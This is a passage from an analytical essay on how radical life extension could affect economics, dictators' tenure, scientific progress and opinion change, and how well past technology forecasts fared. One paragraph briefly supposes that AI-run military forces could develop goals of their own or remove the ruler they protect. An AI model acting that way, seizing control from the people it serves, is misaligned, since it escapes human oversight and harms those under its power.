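Calculating a retirement age of 117 would be pointless, because governments could no longer pay for pensions by taxing wages, and keeping people at work until 117 would produce little. What people could afford would depend on who owned the AI and how governments taxed it. Long lives would make owning investments early more valuable, especially if AI raised returns. At 6 per cent a year instead of 3, $10,000 invested at age 30 would grow to almost $11 million by age 150.

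The income gains that Kuruc and Manley expect would mostly disappear, because more workers would add little to output and AI would come up with many of the new ideas. If output no longer depended on the number of people, a population 25 per cent larger would have 20 per cent less per person, although AI might make everyone so rich that this hardly mattered. More suggests that AI could fill the jobs left empty in ageing countries and help to care for the old. If it did, countries would have less economic need for longer working lives.

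Much of the value that Scott and his colleagues measure would remain, because people would still want more healthy years even if they did not spend them working. AI could also make treatments available to more people by doing the skilled work that makes them expensive. But people who had lost their wages would need a government, or the owners of the AI, to pay for even a cheap treatment.

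## Whether death is needed to end bad rule

A treatment for ageing could stop dictators from dying of old age. They would probably be among the first to get it, and some are already interested. On 3 September 2025, at a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing longer life. According to the BBC's *Hot mic catches Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality*, Putin's interpreter said that repeated organ transplants could make people younger and "even achieve immortality". Xi's interpreter answered that people might live to 150 this century. Putin had then been in power for 25 years and Xi for 13, and neither had said he would step down. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025) reports that Putin also said longer lives would have social, political and economic consequences.

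### Stalin at 140

Stalin had a research programme meant to make him immortal. In a 2018 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan said there was an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be in power if it had worked. Caplan thought that Stalin had worked out how to gain and keep absolute power, and that no other country could force him out once he had nuclear weapons.

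Caplan's argument is about totalitarian rulers, who control every important part of people's lives, not ordinary dictators. He thinks their regimes usually end because freer countries exist. People can see that life is better elsewhere, the freer countries build stronger armies, and the regime's own leaders lose faith in it. If totalitarian governments ruled the whole world, none of this would happen, and he thinks they might last a thousand or even ten thousand years.

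Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Against immortality?*, imagines a button that would have ended ageing for everyone 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 years ago. He would not want to press it. Many repressive dictators die of natural causes, and he fears that without ageing, one of them would have conquered the world and ruled it forever. He would happily raise today's life expectancy by 10 or 50 per cent but would hesitate to multiply it by 100. He tentatively guesses that an ideal society would have immortality but that ours would be worse off with it.

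The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. He finds that dictators are older mainly because they live longer and have become better at holding on to power, not because they take power later in life.

### Four more years

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used records of past political leaders to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. He described the results in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. His method was a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a characteristic such as age changes the risk of an event such as losing power. In its simplest form, a leader's risk after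 t years in office is

h₀(t) · e^(b × age),

where h₀(t) is a baseline that depends only on time in office, and b measures the effect of age. Suppose the records showed that each extra year of age raised the risk by 3 per cent. An 80-year-old would then face 1.03³⁰, or about 2.4 times, the risk of a 50-year-old who had been in office equally long. To model a ruler who does not age, a researcher keeps the age fixed and lets only the time in office increase.

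Sandberg found that dictators who did not age would rule for about four years longer than the current average of about twelve. New dictators have many enemies and often fall quickly. Their risk of losing power drops as they get rid of their competitors, stays low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because of ageing. But relatively few stay in power until they die of old age, because the people around them usually remove them first.

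This is very different from Caplan's estimate. If dictators who do not age rule for 16 years on average, their yearly risk of losing power is about 1 in 16. At that risk, Stalin would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of staying in power for the 65 years between his death and the two interviews. For that chance to be 80 per cent, his yearly risk would have to be about a third of 1 per cent.

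Caplan replied that the average does not apply to truly totalitarian rulers. Of his four main examples, he said, only Pol Pot, overthrown when Vietnam invaded Cambodia, lost power before he died. But Hitler died as foreign armies were taking his capital, so invasion ended two of the four regimes. The other two rulers, Stalin and Mao, died of natural causes while in power, as did the first two rulers of North Korea. These cases fit Caplan's view, but they are too few to support a figure like 80 per cent.

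Sandberg appears not to have published his model, so other researchers cannot check which leaders it covers or how large its margin of error is. Its assumption of proportional hazards, under which age multiplies a ruler's whole risk of losing power, is also questionable. If good bodyguards halve that risk, the model also halves the part that comes from ageing, even though bodyguards cannot prevent a stroke. The model could therefore understate how much ageing matters for the most secure rulers.

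However, slower ageing could make coups more common. Sandberg notes that a dictator's associates may get tired of waiting for their turn. Today an ambitious general of 50 can hope to outlive a president of 75, but if neither ages, the general can take over only by removing him. If this made rivals a third more likely to remove a dictator each year, it would cancel the four extra years.

### What happens after a dictator dies

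A dictator's death does not usually end the dictatorship. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The table uses figures from Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* to compare what happened after these deaths with what happened after autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits.

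| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Same regime in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Same regime in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the ruler left | 6% | 32% |
| If the regime fell, democracy a year later | 30% | 46% |

By these figures, only about 4 per cent of the deaths led to democracy within a year (0.13 × 0.30), compared with about 26 per cent of the other exits (0.57 × 0.46). Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that the people around a dead ruler had chosen to support him rather than challenge him. They want to keep their positions, so they quickly agree on a successor. When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after 25 years in power, his prime minister took over smoothly, although the constitution gave the job to the chairman of the Senate.

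The comparison understates the effect of a ruler's death, because rulers who die in office tend to have unusually stable regimes, while coups and revolts mostly happen in regimes already in trouble. Some regimes also depend much more on one person than others. In highly personalised dictatorships, without a strong party or army behind the ruler, 22 per cent of regimes collapsed when he died, compared with 6 per cent of the rest.

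A leader's death may change a regime's policies even if the regime survives. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of these deaths was close to random, so a change in the economy afterwards was probably due to the change of leader. They compared the change in economic growth from the five years before each death to the five years after with the usual ups and downs in the same country.

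Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed by unusually large amounts after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. A ruler one standard deviation better than the average autocrat added about 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth. The effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to restrain the ruler. Inflation also changed after autocrats died. They found no change in wars, though wars may be too rare for a study of this size to detect a change.

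In China, for example, economic growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after his death. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died. But other countries did worse after their leader died, and the average change across all 57 cases was almost zero.

The two studies are compatible. When Stalin died, the Communist Party stayed in power, but within weeks his successors adopted policies that, as Caplan notes, people would have been shot for suggesting under him. After Kim Jong Il died, his son took over North Korea and carried out many purges.

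If rulers stayed in power longer, a country that happened to get a bad one would therefore suffer for longer. Suppose a ruler is one standard deviation worse than average, and his effect on growth continues for as long as he is in power. After 30 years, his people would have a little over half the income they would have had under an average ruler. After 100 years, they would have about an eighth as much as under an average ruler. Good rulers would also stay longer, but a country gains less from replacing a good ruler than a bad one, so people would lose a valuable chance to escape bad rule.

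It is less clear whether a ruler would get worse with time. De Grey has argued that people may prefer the tyrant they know to an unknown successor, since Lenin's death brought Stalin to power. A critic in The New Atlantis answers that absolute power corrupts, so an immortal tyrant would probably become crueller. Jones and Olken did not find that a leader's age or time in office predicted how growth changed after his death. Nyrup links older leaders to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. But *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, found that growth falls when a dictator has less time left to rule. Old dictators may therefore do some of their harm because they expect to die soon, and a treatment for ageing would change that expectation.

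### Rulers nobody can remove

Cotton-Barratt found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring, because the danger comes from a few exceptional rulers rather than the average one. In the discussion of *Against immortality?*, he imagined that 2 per cent of dictators could hold a country for more than a thousand years. No one could identify them from past records, because all past dictators died within a few decades.

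A small share like this would add up over time. Suppose 2 per cent of new dictators become impossible to remove and the rest rule for 16 years on average. A country that remained a dictatorship would have about six new rulers in a century, and the chance that at least one became impossible to remove would be about 11 per cent (1 − 0.98⁶). There were 55 dictatorships in 2016, so after a century about six of them would have such a ruler. Each of these six would die within a few decades if rulers still aged, but their number would keep growing if rulers did not.

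Some evidence suggests that a few rulers are much more secure than average. The political scientist Erica Frantz told Lyutova (2023), in *A very grim portrait*, that once personalist dictators, who hold power themselves rather than sharing it with a party or army, have ruled for 20 years, they most often leave office by dying, and next most often through revolts. About 40 per cent of long-ruling autocrats die in office, according to Re: Russia (2023). If ageing caused all these deaths and the yearly risks stayed constant, a treatment for ageing would lengthen such rulers' remaining time in power by two-thirds on average, twice the proportional gain that Sandberg found for dictators in general.

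Frantz says that revolts also lead to democracy more often than any other way of removing long-ruling personalist dictators. So although such a ruler's time in power is most likely to end with his death, waiting for him to die is a poor way for a country to become free.

Roman emperors followed a different pattern from Sandberg's dictators. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) found that an emperor's risk of losing power fell for the first 13 years, rose sharply and then fell again. If the risk keeps falling for rulers who stay in power long enough, some who did not age could rule far longer than the average suggests.

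Regimes already outlive their founders. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach (2022)* estimates that half of full autocracies last more than 69 years before becoming democratic, but fewer than 1 per cent last 287 years. This suggests that even very stable autocracies eventually end. But the estimate is based on a period when all rulers aged and all armies consisted of people, so it may not hold if advanced AI changes either of these.

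Supporters of longer life also have a moral reply. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators* asks whether anyone would refuse to cure a fatal disease that everyone had, just to make sure a dictator died of it. Most people would surely not refuse, especially since a successor could continue the tyranny. This reply is strong if longer lives would mean a few longer dictatorships, but weaker if one of them could conquer the world, because everyone who lived later would also suffer.

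A reader of Cotton-Barratt's post argued that longer life would also save brilliant people who do good. They would greatly outnumber dictators, cooperate better and live less dangerously, so their advantage would grow with time. Cotton-Barratt answered that a dictator would attack the people he most feared. The reader's argument is more convincing for a world with many free countries than for people who already live under a dictator.

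### Longer life and loyal machines

Dictators depend on other people to keep them in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and bodyguards can join a plot. If AI could run an army and police force that always obeyed one person, a dictator would have much less to fear from disobedience or plots.

A simple, purely illustrative model shows why this matters so much for the debate about ageing. Suppose a dictator faces a constant yearly risk of losing power to rivals or revolt, r, and another from ageing, a. His average time in power is 1/(r + a) if he ages and 1/r if he does not. To match Sandberg's averages of 12 and 16 years, r must be 1/16, or about 6.3 per cent, and a must be 1/12 − 1/16, or about 2.1 per cent. The table shows what happens as loyal machines reduce r.

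| Yearly risk from rivals and revolt | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 12 years | 16 years |
| 3% | 20 years | 33 years |
| 1% | 32 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 1,000 years |

At today's risk from rivals and revolt, a treatment for ageing adds 4 years to a ruler's average rule. If loyal machines cut that risk to 1 per cent a year, the same treatment adds 68 years. In this model, ageing limits the average rule to 48 years however secure the ruler becomes, and without ageing there is no limit. The real limit is probably lower, because the risk of death rises with age. On the fitted curve for American men, half of those who took power at 50 would be dead by about 82.

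So Sandberg could be right about past dictators and Caplan could still be right to worry about future ones. The political effect of longer life depends on another effect of AI, and someone who studied only one of the two would underestimate the danger. AI might also weaken some of the pressures that Caplan thinks bring totalitarian regimes down. For example, such regimes tend to be poor at inventing things, but one with advanced AI might not need inventive citizens.

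Automated forces might not be this loyal. The engineers who maintain them could take control, another country could hack them, or the AI could develop goals of its own. A system powerful enough to protect a ruler from his generals might also be powerful enough to remove him. The risk might then come from programmers and machines rather than soldiers, instead of falling to 1 per cent.

If AGI makes value lock-in possible, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, a dictator could have his policies enforced long after his death, without changes like those that followed Stalin's death. Ageing would then no longer protect people from his rule. Longer life makes the most difference when a ruler has machines that obey him but cannot build, or does not trust, a system that would carry out his wishes after he dies.

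### Term limits and other remedies

Sandberg thinks term limits are a simple solution to people holding power for too long. He suggests they might even apply to ordinary jobs, so that nobody could do the same one for more than a century. He is more worried about professors than dictators, since senior scientists who never retired could hold back new ideas.

Democracies show that regular turnover can work without waiting for leaders to die. The average age of their leaders has not risen since 1950, although people now live much longer. Elections and term limits mainly prevent very long reigns. In *Forever Leaders*, a reply to Howard (2024), Yoav Ravid notes that democratic leaders and dictators differ less in average time in power than in how much that time varies.

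But a term limit depends on courts, parties and soldiers to enforce it. Both presidents of Turkmenistan stayed beyond their original limits, according to an article in Good Authority. Nursultan Nazarbayev extended his term in Kazakhstan indefinitely in 2009 and ruled for 29 years. Putin obeyed the limit in 2008 by becoming prime minister but kept much of his control. About 40 per cent of non-democracies are personalist. A ruler who did not age would be most dangerous in these countries, and a law would restrain him least there. Howard also considers a term limit too fragile on its own, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that societies would adopt limits on jobs.

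Longer life would give dictators another reason to resist giving up power. Frantz says that personalist rulers cling to power because they have made many enemies and fear exile, prison or death if they leave. A 75-year-old who steps down risks perhaps a decade in prison, but one who no longer ages could risk centuries. An offer of safe retirement abroad might persuade him to go, but he would have to believe that the promise would hold for centuries, and his victims would have to accept that he would never face trial.

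Other countries could refuse to give dictators the treatment. This might work for a difficult procedure that only a few hospitals can perform, but a pill would be easy to smuggle. Refusal also wouldn't stop a dictator whose own country developed the treatment.

Stronger parties and legislatures would help more, since they limit what a ruler can do while he is in power. In Jones and Olken's study, the effects of individual autocrats were concentrated in countries without these institutions. A country has to build them before a ruler becomes strong enough to ignore them.

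Keeping people in control of weapons could shorten bad rule even more. In the model, a ruler who does not age and has loyal machines stays in power for 100 years on average. Denying him the treatment would reduce this to 32 years, but making him depend on human soldiers again would reduce it to 16, and everyone else could still live longer. Developers could build military AI that refuses to help anyone seize or keep power illegally. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the production of advanced chips across democratic countries, and giving many groups access to the best AI, so that no single group can control it. An existing dictator would not accept these limits voluntarily, so other countries would have to control exports of the chips and AI systems his automated army would need.

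## Whether new ideas and moral change depend on generational replacement

Sandberg worries more about long-lived professors than about long-lived dictators, and the concern about professors is old. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up", not because it convinces them. People often shorten this idea, known as Planck's principle, to the saying that science advances one funeral at a time. If the same is true of moral and political ideas, a treatment for ageing could slow social change just as technology speeds up.

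The political scientist Francis Fukuyama told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that longer life is good for each person but would be a disaster for society. He thinks people form their view of the world when young and mostly keep it, so without generational turnover "you'd never have social change". He accepts that people gain knowledge and skill with age, but expects much of it to become rigid and out of date. He suspects that many of his own attitudes merely reflect when he was born. He also thinks there is a good evolutionary reason why people die.

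Bryan Caplan replies in *Fukuyama's Perfectly Horrifying Example* that evolution cannot have made people die for the sake of progress, because there was almost no progress to hold back while humans were evolving. He adds that young people do not have to wait for their elders to leave, since they can start a competing company if an ageing chief executive refuses to give them a chance. This is a good answer for business, but it is weaker in science and politics. Young scientists need grants that established scientists help to award, and young voters cannot form a separate electorate.

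### Scientists who changed their minds

Darwin shared Planck's pessimism. At the end of *On the Origin of Species* he wrote that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and put his hopes in "young and rising naturalists". In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether age had affected how readily British scientists accepted evolution. The few who still rejected it after 1869, ten years after the book appeared, were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. But among the large majority who accepted it within those ten years, older scientists were no slower to do so than younger ones. Ten years is far too short for one generation to replace another, so most of these scientists must have changed their minds.

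Geologists are an even clearer exception. According to Hektoen International, older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large moving plates, earlier than younger ones did. Peter Messeri studied 96 North American earth scientists and found that those who adopted the idea of moving continents by 1963, when most of their colleagues still rejected it, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists converted faster only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967. Messeri's explanation is that supporting a controversial theory can damage a career, and senior scientists are secure enough to take the risk.

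The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concludes from cases like these that the vast majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. Even Planck's story fits his principle badly. His early work on heat won acceptance in little more than ten years, partly with help from Ludwig Boltzmann, who was fourteen years older.

However, these theories all succeeded. If old scientists ever blocked a good theory so thoroughly that everyone forgot it, nobody would have studied how it was received. Most research also lacks evidence as decisive as that for plate tectonics, so a leading scientist's opinion may matter more in ordinary work than in a scientific revolution.

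### What happens after a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested Planck's principle on ordinary biomedical research. Of 12,935 eminent life scientists, they found the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. With software that finds articles with similar words and keywords, they identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these with 31,142 subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive, matched on factors such as the scientist's age and how often the work had been cited.

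After a scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer articles in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while everyone else published about 9 per cent more. The co-authors had written only about a ninth of the articles, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. But the new work was unusually influential. Among the most-cited 1 per cent of articles, the number by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 38 per cent. Most of these authors came from other subfields, and they drew on more recent ideas.

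Hardly any of the dead scientists had been in a position to keep outsiders out of their subfields. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge applications for federal research grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous expert, since outsiders' publications increased most after the deaths of the most eminent scientists. The dead scientists' collaborators may have been more of an obstacle, since outsiders did not publish more after a death in subfields where those collaborators had sat on grant panels.

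This supports Planck, but it does not suggest that science would stop advancing if scientists stopped dying. The newcomers rarely overturned existing ideas. They also published no more in total than before, because they had moved their effort from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues say that the effect on society's welfare is ambiguous, partly because a strong leader can help a young field develop shared methods.

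The study also does not show that a scientist has to die for outsiders to enter a field. It does not compare scientists who died with those who retired or changed subject. If outsiders stay away because a famous expert is active in the field, the expert could solve the problem by leaving it. The newcomers to the subfield were not necessarily young. Someone who worked until 150 could be a newcomer several times, and universities could encourage this by limiting how long anyone runs a laboratory or sits on a grant panel.

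The effect was small when the scientist died old, perhaps because older scientists had already lost much of their influence in their fields. If ageing caused that loss, a treatment for ageing would let them keep their influence for longer, and the deaths of younger scientists would be a better guide to a world without ageing than the deaths of older ones.

Younger biomedical researchers are also more likely than older ones to build on new ideas, according to *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*. Nature News (2015) reports that the analysis covered more than 20 million papers. The teams most likely to try new ideas had a young first author, who usually does most of the work, and a more experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory. Long-lived scientists could therefore be very useful if enough young ones joined them.

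### Telling changed minds from changed generations

When a society's opinions shift, either people have changed their minds or people with different opinions have replaced them. A survey taken at one time cannot show which. If 70-year-olds are more religious than 30-year-olds, they may have become so with age, or they may have grown up in a more religious period. Researchers therefore distinguish the effects of age, period (when the survey takes place) and cohort (people born at about the same time). The sociologist Stephen Vaisey explained in a talk reported by the Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2023) that these effects are hard to separate because any two of a person's age, the survey date and the birth year give the third. Anyone who was 70 in 2020 was born in about 1950, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

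A panel survey helps because it asks the same people the same questions several times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Each person answered three times over four years, at some point between 2006 and 2014. The researchers wanted to know whether changes in people's answers lasted, so they predicted the third answer from the first two:

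third answer = a + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here, a is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the second answer. If people have settled opinions and only waver around them, the first two answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. If people change their minds and don't change back, the second answer is the better predictor and φ rises towards 1.

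For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. When asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 people gave a different answer the second time. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of those people, or 129, would have repeated the new answer the third time, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change. This share was below 1 per cent on most questions and above 5 per cent on none. For some opinions, such as whether people can be trusted, lasting change occurred among people aged 30 and under but not among older people.

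Same-sex marriage was an exception. During these years Barack Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of it, some Republicans followed, and Kiley and Vaisey found clear signs that people of all ages were changing their minds for good. So people can revise even strongly held moral views when an issue gets enough attention and the leaders they trust change sides. Attitudes to marijuana also shifted a great deal in recent years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to new generations.

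An important weakness of their method is that it can miss a change that moves everyone equally in the same direction. Four years is also a short time. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of a lasting change every two years, about a quarter of people would change their minds on a given question during 60 years of adult life, and almost half during 130 years.

Later research has supported both sides. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that people settle most of their opinions before adulthood. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence, from surveys that follow people for much longer, that attitudes change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding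 Differences in Personal Culture* examined 609 questions from surveys in five countries and found that people often change, but usually only a little. In the United States, college graduates changed less often than other people, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that well-educated leaders will keep learning for a century.

### Half as many new adults

Longer lives would slow generational replacement. Suppose everyone becomes an adult at 20, everyone dies at the same age, and the population stays the same size. If people die at 80, each has 60 adult years, so new adults replace one adult in 60 each year, or 1.7 per cent. If people die at 150, each has 130 adult years, and the figure is 0.8 per cent.

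| | Everyone dies at 80 | Everyone dies at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults who are new each year | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Years until half of all adults are new | 30 | 65 |
| Share of adults under 30 | 17% | 8% |
| Age of the middle adult | 50 | 85 |

If couples averaged 1.5 children and had them at 30, each generation would be smaller than the last, and the yearly shares of new adults would be only about 1.2 and 0.4 per cent.

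In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, according to Kiley and Vaisey. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If adulthood lasts 60 years, half of all adults die and are replaced in 30 years, so replacement alone could have removed all of that support if it came entirely from the older half. If adulthood lasted 130 years, only 23 per cent would have died in that time, and at least 17 per cent of adults would still have supported the ban unless some of them changed their minds.

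Change could be even slower in the years just after a treatment arrived, because hardly anyone would die of old age. If new adults kept arriving in the usual numbers, the original group's share would fall only because the population grew, from 40 per cent to about 27 per cent after 30 years.

But generational replacement may be too slow to keep up with an intelligence explosion, whether or not people live longer. If a century of technological progress took ten years, new adults would replace only 17 per cent of the population at today's lifespans, and 8 per cent if people lived to 150. In either case, society could adapt only if most people changed their minds, so longer lives would matter less in that decade than in the century after it.

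### Long experience in a young body

All of this evidence comes from people whose brains aged as they formed habits and opinions. Nobody has yet had 120 years of experience and the brain of a 25-year-old, so nobody knows whether long experience or an old brain makes people less open to new ideas.

In Gizmodo's *Will Old People Take Over the World?*, the sociologist James Hughes argues that ageing is a large part of the problem. Some psychologists have likewise found that normal changes in the ageing brain can increase prejudice. Hughes argues that medicine can fix the problem, and he expects treatments that help the brain produce new cells to make old people as mentally flexible as young ones. He also points out that older Americans have changed their views dramatically on women, minorities and gay rights.

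The results on people over 30 count against his view. If many opinions settle by 30, long before the brain has aged much, making the brain younger might not unsettle them. But around that age people also choose a career, marry and keep the same friends. Someone who started a new career at 70 and another at 110 would go through many more of the events that seem to change people's attitudes. A trial of a treatment that made old people biologically younger could provide the first direct evidence. Researchers could ask patients the same questions about their opinions for several years and compare their answers with those of patients on a placebo.

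### Whether slower change would be a loss

Fukuyama assumes that society needs the changes new generations bring, and most people would agree if they thought of slavery or the rights of women. But almost anyone who judges history by the values it has led to will see it as progress. A medieval bishop would have seen the spread of religious doubt as a decline, and people alive today might feel the same about the values of 2300.

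Slower generational replacement would also slow changes for the worse. People who had lived under a dictatorship could still warn voters about it a century later. In science, a delay of a few decades might matter little over thousands of years. It would give people more time to deal with dangerous inventions, although it would harm patients waiting for a cure.

There is still some reason to expect new generations to improve on old ones. Young people can compare their parents' views with the alternatives before becoming strongly attached to any, while older people tend to defend what they already believe. This matters most if advanced AI could make one generation's values permanent, since no later generation would then correct a mistake that nobody had yet noticed.

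Longer lives could also change what people care about. If everyone dies at 80, almost none of today's adults will be alive in 60 years, but if everyone lived to 150, 54 per cent of adults would live at least another 60 years. Most voters would then have a selfish reason to prevent a disaster 60 years away, whereas today almost all of them would have to act out of concern for other people.

Self-interest of this kind has limits. Many people save too little even for a retirement they expect to reach. At an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss in 60 years counts for only about a sixth as much as the same loss today. A longer life would also give people no selfish reason to care about animals, or about digital minds if these turn out to be conscious. Longer life could make people more concerned about the distant future but less open to new moral ideas.

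### If AI does most of the research

If AI did most research, Planck's principle would matter much less for the discovery of new ideas. An AI system has no reputation to protect unless its developers train it to behave as if it had one. Companies also replace their models every few months, so AI systems doing research would turn over far faster than human researchers do. A copy of a model could move into any subfield without being deterred by the famous expert who works there.

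Generational replacement could still affect whether new ideas are accepted. People would decide which questions to fund and which answers to act on, and the same people might make those decisions for a century. A mathematical proof would meet little resistance because others can check it, but a new theory of consciousness or justice might meet the kind of resistance Planck described.

AI could also entrench old ideas. Models learn largely from existing writing, so they may inherit the assumptions of established experts. If millions of copies of one model did most of the work in every field, they would tend to overlook the same things, and few outsiders would be left to notice. Funders could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and continuing to fund some human researchers, including young ones.

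Moral and political change would depend on people for as long as people vote and hold office. AI might find better arguments or point out contradictions in people's beliefs, but voters would still have to accept them. Fukuyama's concern therefore applies more to values than to science in a world with advanced AI. The evidence that people seldom change their minds after early adulthood is also stronger for values.

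## How well the effects of past technologies were foreseen

In 1970 AT&T started selling a video telephone service in Pittsburgh. The company was right that people would one day make video calls, but it was several decades too early. When video calls became common, they let millions of people work from home, and some moved far from their offices. To foresee all this in 1970, someone would have had to predict the invention, its date and its effects on society. A person can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others. Researchers who score old forecasts have mostly looked at inventions and dates, and much less at effects on society.

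*Welcome to the Future* repeats a list by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke of inventions that people had long expected, including submarines, spaceships and immortality. The list leaves out X-rays because nobody had imagined them. A treatment for ageing would be one of the most widely expected inventions in history, but its effects on society could still surprise everyone.

### Merton's five causes

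In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave five causes for why people so often fail to foresee the results of their actions. He stressed that unforeseen effects are not always bad.

The most obvious reason people fail to foresee the effects of their actions is ignorance. They often cannot know what an action will lead to, and finding out takes time that they need for other things. Another reason is error, such as assuming that what worked in the past will work again. A pension office would make this mistake if it assumed that 90-year-olds will always be too frail to work.

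People may also want an immediate result so much that they ignore its other effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". A patient with heart failure who can get a treatment for ageing has little reason to think about its effects on elections. In other cases, people act on their basic values without considering the results, which may then undermine those values. Merton's example was the Protestant belief in hard work and thrift, which made people rich and so weakened their attachment to a strict and simple life.

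A prediction can change what people do. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Merton argued that socialist preaching helped workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described. This makes forecasts hard to score, because a warning that people act on may later look like a mistake.

### Inventions and their dates

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as right if its average rating was "Okay" or better, which was above the middle rating of "Not yet". About 45 per cent were right by this measure. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication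 and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but no other field did better than 50 per cent.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, and put the odds of some of these as high as five to one in favour. From those odds, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers that they thought each of the hundred was more than 83 per cent likely, so they were hugely overconfident.

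Military forecasters seem to have done better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts. They counted a forecast as right if a system of that kind had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even as an experiment, anywhere in the world, and they could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

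Kott and Perconti also review a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Each forecast named a year, and the event had to happen close to it, within six years either way for a forecast 20 years ahead. If an invention arrived ten years early, such a forecast would count as a failure, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success. The two studies used different forecasts, so nobody can say how much of the difference in success rates comes from this rule, but dates seem much harder to predict than inventions.

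Ray Kurzweil, who expects longevity escape velocity around 2032, has also had trouble predicting dates. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that about as many of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 were true as false, but almost three times as many of those he made that year for 2019 were false as true. Karnofsky thinks Kurzweil was too aggressive overall but had some notable successes.

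Forecasters predicted information technologies more accurately than physical ones in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's. Albright suggests that steady trends, such as the falling cost of computing, explain the difference. There is no such trend for a treatment for ageing, so forecasts of when one will arrive deserve less trust than forecasts of computing power.

### Predictions about the economy, culture and politics

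Karnofsky also asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the predictions of Clarke and two other science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and hired people to judge the predictions it found. It separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture.

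This table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous cases. Karnofsky gives results for all predictions and for technology alone, and the last column is the difference between the two.

| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about technology and the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
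| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

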